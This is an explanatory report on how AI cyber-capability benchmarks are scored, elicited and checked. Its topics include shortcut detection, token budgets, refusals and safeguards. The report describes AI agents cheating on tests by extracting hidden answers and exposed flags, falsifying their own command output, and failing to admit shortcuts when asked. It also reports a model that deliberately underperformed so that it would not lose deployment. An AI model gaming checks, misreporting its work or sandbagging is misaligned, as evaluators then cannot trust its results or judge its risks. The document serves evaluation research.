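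These errors would hardly change the overall result. If the researchers were right whenever they disagreed with a label, and the same error rates held throughout, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves would lose that status and about 20 of the 151 undemonstrated exploits would gain it. The share of flags backed by an attack would fall from 73% to about 70%, though any individual label is much less reliable than this overall share.

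CTF-ABACUS's main weakness is that it infers exploitation without a reference solution. The intended solution to an easy puzzle may be to look in the right file, which resembles stumbling on an exposed flag, so the method may mark some honest solves as undemonstrated. According to the paper, even a human reviewer can't always settle such cases, though honest solves and accidental finds should be clearly distinguishable on substantial tasks. CAISI's experience suggests that supplying the intended solutions would help where they exist.

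### Why a keyword search failed

A keyword search would be much cheaper than reconstructing every attempt. Researchers usually judge a detector by its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it catches. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an AI detector looked for copied answers in a set of science tasks. Judged against human labels, it correctly flagged 29 cases, wrongly flagged 2 and missed 9. Its precision was 29/31, or 0.94, and its recall was 29/38, or 0.76, which gives an F1 of 0.84.

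The keyword check tested alongside CTF-ABACUS found the command that first produced the flag and classified that command by the words it contained. The check scored only 0.28. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries and 28.2% of those backed by an attack, so an alarm was almost no help in telling them apart.

The same command can be legitimate work in one attempt and a shortcut in another. Listing the readable text inside a program is a normal part of analysing it, but it may also print a flag that the task's author left exposed. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs to know what the agent had done before and what the command returned. Simple summaries of a whole attempt, such as which tools the agent used, did little better than chance at separating earned successes from shortcuts.

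Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to detect refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", because models refused in too many different ways. In their test on 400 samples, an AI detector with written definitions achieved an F1 of 0.998. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a detector is unlikely to do as well when it has to decide whether an exploitation was genuine.

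### What AISI learned from asking the models

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often five models attempted shortcuts on its cyber tasks. An AI monitor checked the agents' actions and any available reasoning. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed shortcuts by running it on ones that people had already found. The monitor may still have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds.

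The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates for each model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model made 475 attempts.

| Model | Attempts in which the monitor found a shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
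| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the attempts were independent, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the gaps between neighbouring rows could be. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of shortcuts, and thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal.

These rates include unsuccessful shortcuts, so they don't show how far any score was inflated. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful shortcut. This review makes the results more reliable than raw pass rates, but the monitor and the reviewers could both have missed a shortcut.

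AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They didn't consistently admit to their shortcuts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. An evaluator who relied on these answers would miss shortcuts whether or not the model meant to mislead.

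The models' written reasoning often didn't reveal shortcuts either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it took a shortcut, because the model itself determines how much it writes before each action. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the shortcut. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

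This fits METR's earlier tests, in which monitors detected shortcuts about as well without access to the agent's reasoning as with it. METR suspects the reason is that a shortcut has to appear in the agent's code or other output anyway. Monitors should therefore concentrate on the record of the agent's actions, which is better evidence than its reasoning but not infallible, since some agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs falsified the output of their own commands.

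### Scoring the tainted attempts

Once reviewers have found the attempts that involved a shortcut, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. This choice can greatly affect the result. In Opus 4.8's baseline run in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, for example, only 8 of the 19 passes were clean, and all four failures also involved an attempted shortcut.

| Scoring rule | Opus 4.8's score | What the rule assumes about the tainted attempts |
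|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 23 (35%) | The model could not have solved any of these tasks honestly |
| Count the tainted passes as successes | 19 of 23 (83%) | It could have solved all the tasks it passed |
| Drop the tainted passes | 8 of 12 (67%) | It would have done as well on them as on the other tasks |
| Drop every tainted attempt | 8 of 8 (100%) | It would have done as well on them as on the clean ones |

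Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes once the prompt forbade shortcuts, which suggests that counting the tainted passes as successes gave the closest estimate of its ability in this case. The same rule would have badly overstated models' ability on the three cryptography puzzles that they passed almost only with shortcuts.

Dropping attempts tainted by shortcuts is fair only if agents take shortcuts equally often on easy and hard tasks. If they mostly take them when they are stuck, dropping those attempts removes the hard tasks and raises the score.

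The clearest example of how much this matters comes from a test of software skills, in which METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Using its standard scaffold, METR detected a higher rate of shortcuts in this model than in any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

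METR normally counts attempts that use shortcuts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). These intervals do not account for uncertainty about which scoring rule is right.

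The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few changed results can move the estimate a long way. Dropping the tainted attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either somewhat behind it or possibly far ahead, depending on the rule.

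METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

CAISI suggests discarding tainted attempts when they are rare, which hardly affects the score. When they are common, it suggests adding a check to the grader that marks them as failures. This is easier to defend if evaluators tell the model the rule in advance, so CAISI's revised prompt for CVE-Bench states that the model must exploit the named flaw and that crashing the server some other way will count as a failure.

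Even with a clear rule, a score that counts shortcuts as failures may understate what the model can do, so relying on it to declare a model safe is risky. Publishing both the number of passes without shortcuts and the total number of passes shows readers how much the result depends on the scoring rule. Rerunning the test with the shortcut closed would be more informative, but it takes time. AISI warns that checking for shortcuts already slows its work, and that pressure to keep up with rapid model releases may make thorough checks difficult for outside evaluators.

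## How hard must evaluators try to bring out what a model can do?

A checked success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a different setup. Elicitation means giving a model the prompts, tools and budget it needs for a test to show what it can do. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Twice in 2024, outside teams showed how large this error can be by rerunning well-known security benchmarks with better setups.

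### Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding memory errors in small, artificially generated programs. Models scored so badly that Meta's researchers thought them unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, considered the format unrealistically hard, because the model received a whole source file and had to answer immediately with a string that would break the program. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

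Their own scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked each proposed answer automatically. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 (the maximum) on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on more advanced memory errors.

These headline figures compare single attempts in Meta's paper with up to 20 attempts in Naptime, and the 0.24 and the 0.76 came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo's results allow a fairer comparison. In the two right-hand columns, both setups use a better crash detector that Glazunov and Brand added.

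| GPT-4 Turbo's setup | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory errors | The same, with an easy unintended solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original format, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the scaffold, and even 20 attempts in the old format scored far below one attempt in Naptime. The memory-error results are less clear. The crash detector alone had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score, from 0.16 to 0.32, without helping the model. Many of the programs also crashed when given a trivially wrong input, and the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.58 when Glazunov and Brand fixed this. On the repaired tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score only slightly and lowered Gemini 1.5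 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22. The scaffold mainly made repeated attempts more productive.

After a perfect score, the buffer-overflow tests could measure nothing more in the best models, and Glazunov and Brand called for harder and more realistic benchmarks. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, worked on real software. Willison recounts in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in the database program SQLite before the faulty version was released.

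### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 paper. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 (29%), and later that year a more elaborate scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, then solved 81 of 85 (95%) using only simple, well-known techniques (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

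Again, the headline comparison mixes several differences. The models differed, and the 95% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Turtayev and colleagues also dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they depended on internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA had failed all 15, its 72% on the full set would become 85% on the remaining 85 tasks.

Their results for a single model, GPT-4o, are more informative. With the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt at each, and 43 when given ten. That scaffold allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five, and cut each command's output to 500 characters. The improved scaffold allowed 30 turns, kept the full history, included more hacking tools, and had the model write down a thought before each action. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4o then solved 79, or 81 when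 the stronger model o1-preview wrote the plans. Since GPT-4o solved far more tasks with fewer attempts, most of the gain must have come from the scaffold.

Turtayev and colleagues worried that the model had memorised some answers, because it occasionally submitted flags belonging to other tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Some flags are easy to guess, so this doesn't show how many came from memory, but the score would stay at about 95% without those nine tasks.

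The benchmark no longer separates leading models, but researchers still use it to test small ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for models that can run on a user's own machine. Even for small models, its scores need checking, because the CTF-ABACUS results showed that agents often obtain its flags without executing an attack.

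### What each change adds

The InterCode rows marked "removed" also show the effects of individual changes. Turtayev and colleagues started from their best agent, which solved 81 tasks, and altered one thing at a time.

| Change | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence added to the instructions | Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 20 attempts | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Enforced output format removed | InterCode-CTF | 81 to 73 of 85 |
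| Extra software packages removed | InterCode-CTF | 81 to 78 |
| Planning step removed | InterCode-CTF | 81 to 78 |
| Turns cut from 30 to 10 | InterCode-CTF | 81 to 77 |
| Ten attempts instead of one | InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o, original scaffold | 26 to 43 of 85 |
| 32 steps per attempt instead of 16 | Advanced memory errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 attempts | 0.60 to 0.76 |

The most effective change, adding one sentence to the prompt, also took the least effort. The sentence told the model to find a vulnerability in the program and exploit it to produce a score of 1.0, which neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's had mentioned. Without it, the smaller models often didn't work out what they were supposed to do.

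Removing one part at a time understates how much the parts contribute together. The losses in the table are far smaller than the difference of more than 50 tasks between GPT-4o's first result and its last, because the remaining parts can often make up for the missing one. For example, an agent with five attempts and full notes may hardly need a plan. Some losses are only three tasks, which could be due to chance.

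More elaborate designs don't always help. Turtayev and colleagues had an agent explore several lines of action in parallel and keep the most promising, but it did no better than their simpler agent. Glazunov and Brand found that small models struggled to use Naptime's tools reliably. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in the old format and 0.21 in Naptime, with 20 attempts in each.

AISI's list of elicitation techniques includes having several copies of a model criticise or debate each other's work, but it has no figure for how much this improves performance on cyber tasks. The intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that cooperation between agents can improve performance a lot, but it was not a controlled comparison.

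Further training can raise scores too. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different points in the model's development. The newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. Still, evaluators can't assume that a result for one version of a model holds for later versions released under the same name.

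The paper *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. A model that scores low on release day may therefore score higher later, even if nobody changes it.

### The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and the token budget

Raising the token budget is easy, but until late 2025 it often achieved little. Agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, so the extra tokens mostly raised costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that this changed around November 2025 and that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings.

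In its 2026 study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI varied the number of tokens agents could use in long attacks and counted the steps each agent completed. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones (the 32-step attack on a corporate network) and Cooling Tower (a 7-step attack on an industrial control system).

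Newer models completed many more steps on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This appears to be a relative gain, since 59% more than 9.8 is 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI has separately reported for Opus 4.6 at the larger budget.

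The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI equates those steps with only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack, or 43%. The remaining steps evidently take longer, so gaining one more step late in the attack represents more work than it does early on. (AISI's later reports put the whole attack at 20 hours, which would make the completed share of the work smaller still if the six hours stand.)

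On Cooling Tower, the newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third. Because models completed so few steps there, most of the evidence about token budgets comes from The Last Ones.

Performance there rose log-linearly, which means that each multiplication of the budget by the same factor adds about the same number of steps. Take an invented agent that completes 4 steps with 1 million tokens and gains 2 steps with every doubling. With a budget of *B* million tokens, it completes

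*s*(*B*) = 4 + 2 log₂ *B*

steps.

| Invented budget (million tokens) | Steps completed | Extra tokens for the last two steps (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 32 | 14 | 16 |

The agent keeps improving, but each further pair of steps takes twice as many tokens as the pair before. Raising the invented budget from 16 to 17 million tokens adds less than a fifth of a step, and an evaluator who saw only that comparison might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached a plateau. To look for a plateau, evaluators have to double the budget or multiply it by ten.

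AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but the trend must end eventually because the range has only 32 steps. The figures for large budgets also come from few runs. In AISI's April chart of nine models, none has more than 10 runs up to 100 million tokens, and four have only 5.

For Opus 4.6, the reported figures imply about 5.8 extra steps for each tenfold increase in tokens. If that rate held, completing all 32 steps would take nearly 70 billion tokens, or about $57,000 at the $85 that AISI paid for a 100-million-token run. This rough estimate is probably too low, since the later steps take longer. Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in some of its attempts with only 100 million tokens.

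Both ranges have since lost much of their value for testing the strongest models. GPT-5.5 has also solved The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the full simulation. AISI has built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted route to success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra did.

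Shorter tasks benefit from larger budgets too. In the work with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The agents had a tool that condensed their history to let them keep working for longer, and AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models. Older models with the same kind of scaffold gained less, which suggests that the model matters.

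AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled human would take, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the length of cyber task they could complete was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million.

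Extra tokens may not improve results everywhere. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and METR's results suggest that some software tasks may not benefit much either. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. An agent attacking a real organisation may get less feedback, and repeated testing could alert the defenders.

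### Published rules for elicitation

If evaluators adjust a scaffold until it does well on the test, the result no longer shows how the agent would do on other tasks. Evaluators usually avoid this by adjusting the scaffold on a development set and then measuring the agent on a separate test set. METR (2024) gives guidelines for doing this with autonomous agents in general. It calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

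The evaluators start with basic elicitation, which includes giving the model good tools and some training in following instructions and using those tools. They then read the model's failures on the development set and sort them into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | METR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, including on the test set |
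| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development set, but let it stand on the test set |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or improve it on the development set and accept what remains |

On the test set, evaluators may rerun an attempt that failed for a spurious reason or count it as a success. Counting it as a success assumes that the model would otherwise have solved the task, which may be false. This assumption is cautious when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous capability, but it would make a ranking of models misleading.

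Evaluators must also write down why each imperfect test run failed, so that a third party can check how they classified the failures. METR doesn't want the total score to drop because of decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat, since a developer could use those decisions to make its model look harmless. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Glazunov and Brand did essentially this with CyberSecEval 2.

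AISI published its own protocol, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in July 2025. It tells researchers to establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a pilot study. They must also keep test data from leaking into development and account for differences between the development and test tasks. AISI's teams record their results in a common format and also report the changes that didn't help, so that others don't repeat them. The protocol also covers practical elicitation work, such as fixing glaring failures and trying all the prompting techniques that might help.

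A log of failed changes also helps readers judge a successful one. If a team tries 50 prompts, the best score is probably partly due to luck, and reporting all 50 scores lets readers see how much the result depends on the wording.

Evaluators can treat models equally in a comparison by using the same scaffold for every model or by putting the same effort into finding a good scaffold for each. Using the same scaffold is easier to reproduce, but it can favour a model that suits it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that a change of scaffold helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. METR's guidelines are mainly about measuring one model thoroughly and don't require equal effort across models, though METR does ask evaluators to try the whole procedure on a familiar reference model and check that the score is reasonable. A sensible comparison would report both the result with a common scaffold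 and the best result after the same number of working hours on each model.

Evaluators can also test their elicitation on a model whose hidden ability they already know. METR suggests using a model trained to perform poorly unless it sees a password. If the elicitation works, the score without the password should match the score with it. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques.

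### When the scaffold supplies the skill

Too much tuning causes the opposite error, overstating what the model can do, partly because evaluators select the best result from many attempts. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally good scaffolds once each on the same 40 tasks, and each scaffold has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The best will score about 62% on average, by luck. Reporting that score would overstate the agent's ability by about 12 percentage points. On new tasks, the winning scaffold would score about 50%.

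Turtayev and colleagues spent several weeks improving their agent on the same tasks that produced the final score of 95%, with no separate test set. They installed tools that the model had tried to use and chose among designs by their results on those tasks. The gain from 26 to 79 tasks is much too large to come from lucky choices among designs, but the agent would probably do somewhat worse on new puzzles of equal difficulty.

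The scaffold's designers can also build in their own knowledge of how to attack. In the invented firm's customer portal, the flaw was that the invoice page doesn't check who is requesting an invoice. Suppose the scaffold tests every page for missing ownership checks and gives the model a list of the failures. The agent will find the flaw, but mostly because the designers knew to test for it. If the target had a different kind of flaw, the same agent might find nothing.

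METR's classification helps separate elicitation from task-specific hints. A failure is spurious if evaluators could correct it with a general fact included in every prompt, such as how the tools work. If the model lacked facts or hints that apply only to particular tasks, the failure is real, and evaluators shouldn't correct it on the test set. The sentence that Glazunov and Brand added falls between the two. It explained what the test required, which is fair, but it also revealed that every program contained a vulnerability.

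Changing the model while keeping the scaffold can help show how much the scaffold contributes. When Turtayev and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except planning, the agent still solved 71 of the 85 tasks. GPT-4o had solved only 43 in the original scaffold, despite having ten attempts instead of five. The puzzles were easy and o1-preview's plans helped the smaller model, but a leaderboard that mixed the two scaffolds would still have ranked the weaker model well above the stronger one. In Naptime, by contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on buffer overflows while GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect score, so the scaffold alone can't have solved those tasks.

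A victim suffers the same damage whether the skill came from the model or the scaffold, so if attackers can get the scaffold, the combined result is a reasonable measure of the danger. But the score applies only to that combination. Evaluators can't assume that the same model would get the same score in another scaffold, or that if a new model scores higher in the same scaffold, the model caused all of the increase.

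### When to stop

Evaluators need separate rules for when to stop improving the scaffold and when to stop spending on each attempt. METR's guidelines allow them to stop work on the scaffold once they have fixed all the spurious failures on the development set and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure. This rule is practical but depends on evaluators recognising which failures can be fixed. Meta's team presumably saw no easy fix for its models' low scores, but Glazunov and Brand found one within months.

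The simplest rule for spending is a fixed token budget. It's cheap and makes tests repeatable, which is why AISI still uses 2.5 million tokens per task for its long-term trend. But the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators also learn little about a model's limits from a fixed budget if the score is still rising when the tokens run out.

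Evaluators can instead continue until the score levels off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. A real plateau would be strong evidence about that model in that scaffold, but on The Last Ones AISI hadn't reached one at 100 million tokens. A flat stretch can also be misleading. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but then stalled around step 11. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it lacked the latter, a better scaffold might help it get further.

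AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Each success is expensive when the budget is so small that almost nothing succeeds, or so large that much of the money goes to attempts that are already hopeless. The cost per success should be lowest somewhere in between, and AISI suggests that point as a good place to stop.

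That point is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but it can be well below the model's limit. Suppose, in another invented case, that ten attempts at $5 each produce two successes, and ten at $20 each produce five. Each success costs $25 at the smaller budget and $40 at the larger one. A determined attacker would accept the higher cost, so an evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would report a 20% success rate for a model that could reach 50%.

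Risk assessments are therefore best run with a budget matched to a stated type of attacker. AISI's protocol describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing resources available to them. A beginner might get a public scaffold and a plain prompt, while an experienced criminal group might get a tuned scaffold and many parallel attempts. Evaluators would still have to guess what each attacker can do, but stating their guess would let readers dispute it.

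To match the attacker, evaluators would usually need larger token budgets than a standard test allows. At the price of the Opus 4.6 runs, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and few attackers would give up after spending that. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even a beginner can pay that, and raising a token limit takes no technical skill.

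Governments and large criminal groups could spend far more on an attack than evaluators can on a test. To estimate what a model could do with such spending, evaluators can test it at several budgets, publish all the scores and extrapolate to larger budgets. METR (2026) also treats scores as a function of spending, for both humans and agents, and generally assumes that agents' gains diminish faster. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such predictions will be least reliable for attacks that depend on one difficult step, because a model may make no visible progress on that step until its budget is large enough to solve it.

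## Could a low score come from refusal or deliberate underperformance?

Even with good tools and a large budget, a model fails any task it doesn't attempt. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages under the standard prompt, and on 13 tasks it made no tool calls. Transcripts in the study averaged about 111 messages. The researchers decided that the run contained no valid attempts and excluded it.

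Including the run would hardly have changed the estimate of Grok 4.20's skill, because the model had only two clean passes under the baseline prompt and one under the severe prompt. But it would have made the model look much better behaved, because a model that does nothing takes no shortcuts, and Grok 4.20 attempted them on 52% of tasks under the baseline prompt and 43% under the severe prompt.

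### Four failures with the same score

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the skill, it refuses, a filter outside the model blocks it, or it holds back on purpose. The grader records a 0 in every case.

| Reason for failure | What the transcript usually shows |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Relevant attempts that go wrong, often until the budget runs out |
| The model declines | A stated refusal, an early stop, or help with only the harmless parts |
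| A filter stops it | An error or a blocked request, or an answer from a different model |
| The model holds back | Possibly a stated plan to fail, but otherwise the same as an honest failure |

Refusals can be hard to recognise. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which may answer only part of a dangerous question. A reader could mistake such an answer for ignorance. The message counts alone don't establish whether Grok 4.20 was declining the tasks or something in the setup had failed.

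Filters can be even harder to notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how classifiers screened each prompt to this Anthropic model and either blocked the ones they flagged or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the Claude Code scaffold, only a separate log recorded the switch, so an evaluator who read just the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks for this reason. Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, scores far higher on exploit development.

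A results table can distinguish the reasons for a low score. *Pentest Tests*, a small comparison by the practitioner raesene, uses separate labels for "Refused", "BLOCKED", "Timeout" and "Not exploited". In one scenario, a pass rate would have given four models the same zero, although Fable 5 refused, GPT-5.5 was blocked, Gemini 3 Flash ran out of time and Opus 4.8 tried and failed.

### What to do with a refusal

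Evaluators can count refusals as failures, drop them, or count them as successes to get an upper limit on the score. In a 60-question biology test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.33% when refusals counted as failures and 90.00% when they counted as successes. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as a warning threshold, so whether Astra crossed it depended only on how refusals were counted.

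Those scores imply 38 correct answers and about 16 refusals or evasive answers. The table compares them with the results of an invented test of 100 cyber tasks, in which a model solves 10, refuses 40 and fails the other 50.

| Refusals count as | Biology test | Invented cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 63% | 10% |
| Nothing (dropped) | 86% | 17% |
| Successes | 90% | 50% |

Dropping refusals, like dropping attempts that involve shortcuts, raises the score if the dropped tasks are harder than the rest. The refused tasks may well be harder in cyber tests, because a model that explains a flaw may refuse to write the exploit. Counting refusals as successes is a cautious choice in the biology test, where the model answers most other questions correctly. In the invented cyber test, it produces a range from 10% to 50%, which is too wide to be very useful.

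An average can also hide the effect of refusals. When the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On one set of graduate-level science questions, however, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had answered the questions that Fable 5's filters stopped, so the higher figure wasn't purely Fable 5's. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so counting refusals as failures would reveal almost nothing about its hacking skill.

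### Testing with safeguards reduced

Evaluators often switch off the public version's filters, partly because of refusals. Anthropic calls this standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations. The resulting score estimates what the model could do if its safeguards failed, or what a customer with special access could do with it.

A model can still refuse with the filters off, because developers such as OpenAI also train models to refuse. Some developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version without the trained refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and a "railfree" one.

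A helpful-only version isn't a perfect substitute, because its different training may change its skills as well as its willingness. The helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the ordinary one on one of OpenAI's biology tests (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on another (0.45 against 0.42), though these gaps are small and may be due to chance. OpenAI reported the higher result for each test.

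The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models with very different safeguards. AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to reduce refusals. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept its own safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It also scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench gives credit for progress towards an exploit. The final stage is running the model's own code on the target, which Kimi K3 did not achieve in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

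Refusal probably doesn't explain that zero, since the model attempted the work. However, the assessment gives no count of partial refusals. It was also preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting setup limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps reflects underlying capability rather than what an ordinary user can get. Kimi K3 could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger US model whose public version refuses to help. Underlying capability is the better guide to the long-term risk of open-weight models because, as AISI notes, people can remove the safeguards after release.

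### The public version needs its own test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, is unusually clear about which model each result describes. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the general public gets. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers block riskier requests and some harmless ones.

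OpenAI's Astra shows how much refusals can change a test result. In OpenAI's tests, the model took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and build a working exploit, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Experts supervised but offered no ideas. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard public version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit.

Running the same benchmark on the public version shows only what happens when a user asks directly and accepts the first refusal. Evaluators also need to know whether the safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying, and how often they obstruct legitimate security work. The results can become outdated quickly, since a developer can retune its classifiers at any time without changing the model.

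### Have models been caught sandbagging?

Most of the evidence shows that models can deliberately underperform when somebody tells them to, gives them a reason to or trains them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such research, describes a study that gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

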